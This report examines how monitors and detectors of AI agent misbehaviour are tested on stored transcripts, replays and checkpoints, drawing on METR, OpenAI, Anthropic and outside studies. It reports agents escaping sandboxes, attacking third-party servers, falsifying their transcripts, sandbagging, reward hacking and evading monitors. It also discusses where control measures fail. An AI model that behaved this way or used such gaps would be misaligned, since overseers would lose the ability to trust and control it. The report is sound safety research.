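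METR assembled MALT by looking for certain outcomes or producing them on request, rather than by collecting transcripts before the outcomes were known. It warns that the frequency of misbehaviour in MALT is not a meaningful estimate of how often such behaviour occurs. The human-reviewed controls were not a random sample of ordinary runs, so a detector with a 5% false-positive rate on them could have a higher or lower rate elsewhere. METR also calculated the detection rates using the threshold that gave a 5% false-positive rate on the same transcripts, whereas a developer would have to set the threshold beforehand.

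MALT's sandbagging cases all come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while its controls come from many models, so a classifier trained on them could learn to recognise that model rather than sandbagging. METR's monitors are less exposed to this problem because METR did not train them on MALT, but the staged cases may still be easier to detect than natural ones. Researchers also can't use MALT to measure lead time, because its labels don't record when people discovered each case or link it to earlier runs by the same agent.

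### OpenAI's comparison with employee reports

Employees who work with AI agents sometimes notice misbehaviour themselves, which gives a developer cases found independently of its monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI compared employee reports with alerts from the monitor on its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor had covered tens of millions of runs over five months. It had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as other incidents that people might have missed. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate red-teaming, and no real conversation reached the highest level.

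The perfect record is stronger evidence the more cases employees reported. If they reported 10, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would have about a 6% chance of catching them all. If they reported 100, the result would rule out a miss rate above about 3%, at 95% confidence. In either case, the comparison doesn't measure how much misbehaviour both the monitor and employees missed, because employees mostly report what they can see, such as a deleted file or a strange message.

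OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate. A thousand alerts in tens of millions of runs is at most one alert per 10,000 runs, but the alerts include red-teaming and real misbehaviour as well as any false alarms. Readers could estimate the rate only if OpenAI said how many alerts reviewers judged to be wrong. The comparison covers the five months in which the monitor was running, so it doesn't test a new detector on older records.

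### The closest test with controls

None of the tests described here is a blind evaluation of a frozen detector on earlier transcripts, with controls sampled from the same archive. The closest is in Anthropic's April report, which compares a monitor's results on known internal incidents with its results on ordinary traffic. One version of the monitor produced its result immediately, while a later version reasoned before producing one.

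| Material | Immediate verdict | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Internal transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The rates for ordinary traffic are probably close to false-positive rates, because misbehaviour is rare. But the two versions ran at different stages of the model's internal use, so the difference between 0.3% and 1% may partly reflect a change in the traffic. People had often, but not always, found the real cases independently of the monitoring system, and the exceptions could make its detection rate look too high. With only seven real cases, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 49% to 97% for the first version and 36% to 92% for the second. The second version did better on the synthetic transcripts and slightly worse on the real ones, but there are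 far too few real cases to tell whether the slightly worse result is more than chance.

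## Re-running stored models and replaying stored records

A transcript records only one of the ways a situation could have gone. Researchers can run the situation again to learn what else the model might have done and whether a new detector would intervene.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model, trained to work alone for long periods, that kept working around restrictions where earlier models had given up. In one case it left its sandbox, the sealed environment it ran in, and posted results publicly although its instructions were to post them only internally. OpenAI suspended access and built a monitor that reads the whole run so far, instead of judging each action separately, and can pause the session. It then re-ran "a small set" of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place.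 OpenAI does not give the exact number.

The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and failed only because the command timed out. Under a method that counts attempts as cases, such as METR's, this would be a miss regardless of its severity.

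The test gives no false-positive rate because every environment in it had already produced misbehaviour. Even a monitor that paused every session would have caught everything. The monitor evidently raised false alarms in use, since OpenAI calls the first version deliberately conservative and has been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. To measure the false-positive rate, OpenAI would have to run the same monitor in environments where the model had behaved well.

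The true-positive rate would also be hard to interpret. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these failures, so the test did not use unseen cases. The model also acted anew in what OpenAI calls a replay. As the company notes, it might not repeat the same misaligned action, so someone has to label each new run.

### Re-enacting an incident

Anthropic used saved models to investigate its cybersecurity incidents. Its researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, had the model continue from there many times, and used a language model to grade the continuations. For continuations longer than one turn, another Claude model simulated the tool outputs.

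Resampling made one incident look less reassuring than it did in the transcript, where the internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic resampled from that point for up to 10 actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of continuations. It might still have stopped later. If each stretch of 10 actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are strongly correlated, the attack could have continued indefinitely.

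Researchers can also edit a stored transcript before resampling to see what changes. Anthropic added evidence that the target was real at the point where Claude Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing malicious software. The model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. A monitor that relied on the model's stated beliefs would have received very different text before the same action. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the software by its original route.

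A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of continuations when it came right before the continuation, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Other models can continue the same transcript. From the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time, so testing only this transcript would have made Opus 5 look like the safest of the three. From the internal research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5.1 did so about 75% of the time.

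Because these continuations put a model in the odd position of picking up after another model's actions, Anthropic also rebuilt the situations as simulations and ran each model from the start. In one simulation, the only solution to a hacking exercise was outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The other simulation gave models tasks they could not complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

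| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The differences between models are more informative than the rates, because the automated auditor that ran the simulations was trying to bring out bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that the situation was at least partly fake. The simulations therefore cannot show how often the same models would act this way if they believed the situation was entirely real.

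Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. Without that comparison, the production models' results might only have meant that the simulation could not elicit the attack.

Re-running a saved model lets detector testers see what the model does after an alarm, which a stored transcript cannot show. When Anthropic continued Mythos 5's run from an action that the classifier in Claude Code had blocked, the model often tried something similar and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 usually gave up its attack on the real target. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these continuations, so it cannot say how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

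Resampling could also supply closely matched cases and controls. When a model misbehaves in some continuations but not in others, the two groups share a history, so a detector cannot tell them apart by recognising the task. But even a thousand continuations of one incident would add little to the effective number of cases.

### Forecasting behaviour from stored conversations

Stored conversations can help predict how a model will behave once it is released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI releases. They cut each sampled conversation after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour as their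 forecast, and after release they ran the same grader on real replies.

The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, based on conversations with GPT-5.2, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
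| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers finalized these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 cases that allowed a comparison, while OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average.

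Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. Williams and colleagues went back to simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found that an automated audit of them would have revealed the behaviour before release. Their paper follows a December 2025 OpenAI study of "production evaluations" by three of the same researchers, and uses a refined version of its misalignment categories. The finding is encouraging, but it is one success with one fairly common behaviour. An audit that finds only a third of new misbehaviours would pass such a test a third of the time.

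For GPT-5.4, the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference between the new replies and the real ones had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

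These results validate a forecast of behaviour, not a detector. The same grader scored the simulated and the real replies, so its mistakes affect both. If it missed half of all fabricated facts, the forecast and the outcome would both be half as high as they should be and would still agree. The researchers also concluded that GPT-5.4 had introduced no new kind of misalignment in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations. That conclusion relies on their assumption that the audit finds every new kind that occurs at least 10 times in the sample of about 700,000. They did not measure this true-positive rate.

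The simulated conversations could still be useful specimens for testing detectors, because they look natural to a model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 internal coding runs, using a language model to simulate the tools' responses. Another model, asked to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated, at first chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the tool simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to services.

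Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. Despite a gap of two to three years, the method reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use.

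Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors were much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Errors in the six categories most relevant to agents were about 37 times as large as in the others, which is unsurprising given that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

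Neither source of conversations helps much with rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and the most serious incidents may well be rarer than that.

### One model reading another's transcripts

*AgentDecept* tested a detector directly. Zhang and colleagues replayed Gemini's transcripts through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on one layer of GLM's activations, with a separate probe for each kind of deception: false claims, concealment and evasive wording. Real examples of concealment and evasion were scarce, so they also had Gemini 3.8 Flash write deceptive and honest dialogues from 12 templates.

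On real Gemini runs, the probe for false claims had an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.979, but at strict thresholds it missed many cases:

| False alarms allowed on neutral turns | False claims caught | Any of the three kinds caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 7 of 39 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 14 of 39 (35.9%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |

With so few cases, the 95% interval for the 56.8% runs from about 41% to 71%. The right-hand column adds only two cases, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about concealment or evasion.

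The table also gives the detection rate per run but the false-positive rate per turn, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently at 2% per turn, about 28% of harmless runs would have at least one. The AUC suggests that the true figure is much lower. If it compares whole runs, as the counts of 37 cases and 295 controls suggest, at most about 5% of the controls scored above the threshold that caught 56.8% of cases. A developer would still want the false-positive rate per run, because people review runs.

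Using GLM as the reader also limits what the probe can detect. Suppose one model knows that its report is false and another believes it, but the two produce exactly the same transcript. GLM would compute the same activations for both, so the probe would score them the same. A probe on the acting model's own activations could in principle tell them apart.

In its work on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic used the model's own weights and applied the method that translates activations into text. The model referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the translation indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the translations can be wrong. But if the signal is genuine, a different model reading the same text would have had no access to it.

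Researchers could measure the loss with an open-weight model. They would train one probe on the model's own activations and another on a second model's activations for the same transcripts, then compare the probes' detection rates at the same false-positive rate.

### Whether an internal signal comes first

Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to test whether a model changes internally before its behaviour does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a candidate signal of such a change in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", is normally active in text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing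 it made misaligned versions behave better.

The researchers then trained models on 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data. The feature was already more active at 5% bad data, where the models still scored 0% on the test of misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for computer code. The feature was thus more sensitive than the behavioural test, but this does not show that its activity rises before misalignment appears during training. Each result came from a separately trained model, so the increase at 5% could be a warning of later misalignment or a false alarm.

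Results from a different model, which Wang and colleagues trained to reward hack on coding tasks, give more reason to take the signal seriously. This model also scored 0% on the misalignment test while the feature was more active, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

Anthropic's 2025 experiments on reward hacking followed a model during training. As the model learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks, its scores rose on all six measures of broader misalignment. Anthropic dated the start of reward hacking to the point where it succeeded in more than 2% of attempts. The six measures describe behaviour, so they cannot show whether an internal signal came first.

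*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* tests this more directly. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with a flawed scorer and asked each checkpoint the same questions about the same solutions. They recorded when each of three abilities appeared in the model's activations and in its answers. Sustained reward hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of attempts at two consecutive evaluations, began around training step 164.

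| Ability | Step at which it appeared in activations | Step at which it appeared in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the flawed scorer will accept | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how a flaw can be exploited | 96 | 103 |

A combined score, based on answers that showed all three abilities, passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate could predict. Among checkpoints that hacked in less than 5% of attempts, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 37% for those with the highest scores and 5% for those with the lowest.

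The researchers derived the activation signal from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had become established, and then applied it to earlier checkpoints. That is a legitimate use of an archive, but a developer who wanted a warning during the run would have needed a signal from a previous one. The earliest sign is also not specific to hacking, because any developer wants a coding model to learn to recognise correct solutions.

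Another experiment shows how hard it is to judge whether such an alarm is false. At step 180, the researchers switched a copy of the model to a correct scorer. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its combined score stayed near 0.73. A detector based on that score would have kept flagging the model even though it now rarely hacked. But when the researchers restored the flawed scorer, the model returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score seems to measure the model's readiness to cheat when cheating is rewarded, so whether the alarm was false depends on whether the developer wanted to detect current misbehaviour or predict future misbehaviour.

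The 40-step lead also comes from training that ended in hacking. The trait-space study of emergent misalignment, which included matched harmless runs, found an average lead of only 0.4 steps. The two studies used different models and training and tracked different misbehaviour, so the gap has several possible explanations. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes tracking internal measures throughout harmful training and comparing them with matched harmless runs.

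Some recent work looks for early signs within a single attempt. According to *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), a model's activations can often reveal reward hacking while it is still writing a response that looks harmless or ambiguous. *Breaking Bad* (2026) studies an internal state that corresponds to a task "going badly". The state becomes stronger as the number of failed tests in the prompt increases, but not as the number of seconds the tests took increases. The researchers identified this state without any examples of hacking, so a developer could look for it in old checkpoints before knowing of any cases. Any detection would probably need a second check, since many tasks go badly without the model cheating.

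Researchers can also test what caused a change by resuming training from an intermediate checkpoint under different conditions. Anthropic did this with a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, and scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2. The version that became Mythos 5 ended at about 4.1, and another version that trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries ended at about 2.8. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave such tasks out of Mythos 5's training.

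## How a retrospective result can mislead

The rates measured for a detector can be wrong because the stored records are faulty or because researchers tested it badly. The attack on Hugging Face is a rare case in which outsiders could examine faulty records. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, work in its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and what was missing from the evidence. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

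### Missing and false records

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts. To check how complete these were, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of it. Most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done. Because the researchers sampled messages, an agent that read the board but rarely wrote to it would hardly affect the result.

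Gaps in archived transcripts mostly hide brief misbehaviour. If each action independently has a 10% chance of being missing, a perfect detector will find 90% of the runs with one forbidden act and 99% of those with two. The effect on the measured true-positive rate depends on which records the labellers use. If they use separate network logs, a run whose only forbidden act is missing from the transcript counts as a miss, and the detector looks worse than it would on complete records. If they use the same transcripts, they will mislabel that run as a control, and the error will go unnoticed.

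Some of the transcripts also appear to end early. A shorter transcript gives a detector fewer chances to raise an alarm, true or false. If a detector rarely raises false alarms, cutting a harmless run in half roughly halves the chance of a false alarm in that run. Researchers can compare cases and controls over the same number of actions, but this leaves out any misbehaviour that came later.

A complete record of an interrupted run can also mislead. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something external shut them down before they could submit their work. Nobody knows what they would have submitted, so a study of false reports should exclude these runs rather than count them as controls.

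Losing an earlier message store can make misbehaviour seem to have started later than it did. An agent's transcript shows agents exchanging messages on 26 June through the repository from which they installed software. OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased those messages, and the main surviving message board began on 8 July. Anyone who had only that board would date the onset 12 days too late. A detector that flagged a transcript on 1 July would then seem to have predicted the misbehaviour or raised a false alarm, when it had actually detected misbehaviour already under way. OpenAI has said that agents used such boards in training as early as May, so even 26 June is too late for the onset of the wider behaviour.

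The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct those. Many runs lasted several days. If researchers can date an alarm only to a run, the date could be off by as much as the three days between the first message on the board and the break-in.

Agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The falsified entries that the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. At least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases examined, they wanted to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts.

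False entries in transcripts can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose they hide the misbehaviour in 7 of 100 cases, and the detector catches 80% of the other 93 but none of the 7. Its true-positive rate is about 74%, but labellers who rely on the same transcripts will find only the 93 visible cases and report 80%. The remedy is to compare the transcripts with records that the agents could not reach. This requires a second logging system, custody rules to protect it, and someone to match the two sets of records. Any disagreement between them may be a logging fault rather than a false entry.

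### When an AI reader takes the agent's side

Most of the transcripts were very long, many of them millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, using roughly $400,000 of free credits. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was analysing, and they worry that its summaries made the agents' reasoning and deception look more innocent than they were. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately.

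Another test suggests how large this effect can be. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed simulated runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed the violation in 19% of runs when it saw only the actions and in 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of runs or explain the result. Other tests have found that reasoning helps a monitor, as it did with METR's sandbagging cases.

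A biased reader does the most damage when it supplies the labels, because a detector based on a related model may miss the same violations and still appear to catch everything. Developers can reduce this risk by using labelling models from different companies, running each with and without the reasoning, and having people check a random sample. These steps multiply the cost of labelling, and developers may not be allowed to send private transcripts to another company's model.

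### Keeping only the runs that looked suspicious

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later provided 1,196 from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their account as they received more material.

A developer that keeps only flagged transcripts builds the same kind of selection into every later test. In this invented example, an old monitor has reviewed 100,100 runs, and researchers want to test a new detector:

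| | Old monitor flagged | Old monitor did not flag | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Cases the new detector flags | 54 (90%) | 16 (40%) | 70 (70%) |
| Harmless runs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless runs the new detector flags | 200 (20%) | 100 (0.1%) | 300 (0.3%) |

If the developer has kept only the first group, it will measure a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%, when the actual rates are 70% and 0.3%. The measured true-positive rate is too high because the same cases are easy for both detectors. The measured false-positive rate is too high because the surviving controls are the harmless runs that look most suspicious.

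Keeping the text of every run costs little and lets researchers add a random sample of unflagged runs, which corrects the false-positive rate. To correct the true-positive rate, they still have to find the missed cases through another source, such as complaints or network logs.

Even the broader search of OpenAI's transcripts has a drawback as a source of test cases for detectors. It selected transcripts containing the message store's name followed by a two-letter prefix that the agents used. A detector that looked only for that text would catch all 1,196 transcripts but would probably catch nothing in the next incident.

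### A detector that has read about the case

The prefix also appears in the investigators' public report, along with the names of several agents and quotations from their reasoning. A language model trained after August 2026 may have had that report in its training data. If that model is used as a monitor, it might flag the transcripts because it recognises the incident, even if it cannot detect similar misbehaviour elsewhere.

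The most reliable way to keep a monitor from recognising an incident is to use one whose training data end before anyone published an account of it. But this excludes the newest models, which are often the most capable, and the gap between the permitted monitors and the best ones grows each year. Researchers can instead test on unpublished incidents, though outsiders then cannot check them. Replacing names and other distinctive details is easier, but the monitor may still recognise the incident from the sequence of events. Researchers can at least run the monitor on the original and altered versions of each transcript. A large drop in detection would suggest that the monitor had relied on the removed details.

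### Tuning on the same archive

The more versions of a detector researchers try on the same cases, the more likely it is that one will score well by luck. Suppose they test 20 versions on 40 cases, and each version would catch 70% of cases in the long run. If the versions' results were independent, the best would score about 83% on average. Real versions tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect, but researchers who report only the best score will still usually overstate how well that version works.

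A monitor can also improve on the known cases by becoming too specialised. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), researchers trained monitors on particular kinds of misbehaviour. The monitors became much better at detecting those kinds, but their detection of other kinds stayed weak or got worse. The researchers repeated the experiment with the model Qwen3-8B to check whether the problem was that the monitor was too small, and they found the same pattern.

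The remedy is to seal a separate set of cases for each major version and count every time anyone scores it. Because there are few known incidents, these sets will be small. With only 30 independent cases per version, a measured rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. For detectors that should work on new kinds of misbehaviour, holding back a whole kind is better than holding back a random third of the cases.

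### Old records and new models

Security researchers encountered the effect of time when testing detectors of malware, software written to do harm. Published tests on Android apps had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are real.) *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that two mistakes commonly inflated such scores. Researchers divided their samples without regard to date, so a detector could learn from apps that did not yet exist when the test apps appeared. They also used an unrealistic mix of harmful and harmless apps. The paper set rules that prevent both mistakes and tested three detectors on 129,000 apps from a period of more than three years. Even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time, according to an extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024).

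A jailbreak detector showed the same decay. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a model's safety training, and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, and arranged them by date. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own predictions, without new human labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed over the period from 4% to 0.3%. The method works only if jailbreaks change gradually, because a detector that misses a completely new kind will label it harmless and then be trained on that wrong label. A second detector, which tested whether a suspicious prompt could make a model answer known harmful questions,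 caught some of the new kinds. Overall, it missed more jailbreaks, 4.1%, even at a higher false-positive rate of 1%.

The study probably understates how fast a determined attacker could make a detector obsolete, because it assumes attackers don't know about the detector. The dates are also partly simulated. For one source, the researchers sampled jailbreaks for each day according to their popularity on a website at the time.

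When the model itself misbehaves, the change may come suddenly with a new release. UK AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives the results for the least protected sandbox. Earlier models escaped without triggering an alarm in fewer than 15% of the attempts they carried out, but Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 45%. A newer model, which the institute identified only by a code name, did so in 32%.

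These figures differ from miss rates because an attempt could also fail without raising an alarm. They also exclude runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it got out unnoticed in about 16% of the total. The version tested had its safeguards turned off. Even so, a developer who had measured the monitor only on older models would have greatly overestimated how well it worked on this one.

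Changes between models also affect monitors that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions to alter their written reasoning. For medium-length reasoning, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports success rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The test measures what a model can do when asked, and a model may never do so unprompted. But a monitor's good results on GPT-5.5 transcripts may not carry over to later models, because GPT-5.5 could barely control the text the monitor was reading.

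Old records are still useful. WildChat conversations, for example, have helped reproduce newer models' behaviour. But researchers should test in the order a developer would have had to work, by setting up the detector on older models, testing it on the next generation, and reporting each generation separately. The newest models will have the fewest known cases, so their results will be the least precise even though they are the most relevant. The developer also has to label new material and repeat the test at every major release.

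### What ovarian cancer screening found

Even a sound retrospective test cannot establish whether using the detector will prevent harm. Ovarian cancer research shows why. Most women are diagnosed at an advanced stage, when few survive for long, whereas more than 90% of those diagnosed at the first stage survive. A test that finds the cancer earlier therefore seems likely to save lives.

Many candidate markers failed before researchers got to that question. The PLCO trial, a large US study of screening for prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer, had stored blood from women who later developed ovarian cancer. In *Ovarian cancer biomarker performance in prostate, lung, colorectal, and ovarian cancer screening* (2011), Cramer, Bast and colleagues tested 35 markers on samples from 118 of these women and 474 controls. Most of the leading markers did as well as they had in earlier tests on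 blood taken within six months of diagnosis. All of them did worse on blood taken earlier, and CA125, which doctors already used, remained the best single marker.

Combining markers helped little. Zhu, Pinsky and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for evaluating biomarkers for early detection*, tested five panels of six to eight markers on PLCO blood, without telling the laboratories which samples came from cases. One panel performed about as well as CA125 alone, with a true-positive rate of 69.2% and a false-positive rate of 3.4% in the year before diagnosis. The other four did worse. The researchers used the samples to look for better panels only after this blind test, so the search could not influence the first result. A model based on all 28 markers also did not improve on CA125.

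Later results are similar. In *Prospective evaluation of 92 serum protein biomarkers for early detection*, a European study of 91 cases and 182 controls, nine proteins separated cases from controls fairly well overall but poorly in blood taken more than nine months before diagnosis. *Improved early detection of ovarian cancer using longitudinal multimarker models* reports a more encouraging true-positive rate of 85.7% up to a year before diagnosis, at a false-positive rate of 4.6%. But the researchers developed and tested those models on blood from only 80 women, and call for independent validation.

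CA125 did reach a full trial. The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) randomly assigned women aged 50 to 74 to one of three groups. One had a yearly CA125 test, interpreted by its change over time, with ultrasound if the result was worrying. Another had a yearly ultrasound, and the third had no screening. Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2021), in *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up*, report what had happened after a median of 16.3 years:

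| Group | Women | Ovarian or tubal cancers | Deaths from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly CA125 test | 50,625 | 522 | 296 |
| Yearly ultrasound | 50,623 | 517 | 291 |
| No screening | 101,314 | 1,016 | 619 |

The blood test did find cancers earlier. Compared with no screening, it led to 47.2% more diagnoses at the first stage and 24.5% fewer at the fourth. But the death rate was only about 4% lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.58). Ultrasound did not significantly reduce deaths either (p = 0.36). After 11 years, deaths had appeared to be 15% lower in the blood-test group, so the researchers followed the women for longer to find out whether the effect was real.

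One reason for the result is that diagnoses at the third and fourth stages together fell by only 10.2%, which could also be due to chance. Earlier treatment may also have made little difference for some of the cancers found earlier. If doctors diagnose a woman two years sooner and she dies on the same day as she otherwise would have, she survives two years longer after diagnosis without living any longer. The trial therefore counted deaths in each whole group instead of measuring survival after diagnosis.

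Screening can also do harm. The review *Ovarian cancer screening* reports that 118 women in the screened group of the PLCO trial died of ovarian cancer, compared with 100 in the control group. About 15% of the women who had surgery after a false alarm had a serious complication. The US Preventive Services Task Force does not recommend routine screening for women at average risk, according to the review *Screening, Risk Reduction Strategies, and Clinical Management of Unaffected Carriers*.

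### Alarms that prevent no harm

A monitor prevents harm only if its alarm leads to a useful response, such as an automatic safeguard or human review. OpenAI had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the software repository caused an outage, which led to a security investigation the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations and dealt with the weakness that had given agents administrator access. It approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day agents were communicating through the repository again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

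In a retrospective study, researchers would count the outage as a correct alarm a week before the break-in, but the response to it did not prevent the attack. They can't tell from transcripts whether a better detector would have helped, because that depends on what OpenAI would have done with its alarm. A developer can partly address this by deciding in advance who will receive each kind of alarm and what they may stop. It can then rehearse the response with old alarms, though this takes staff time.

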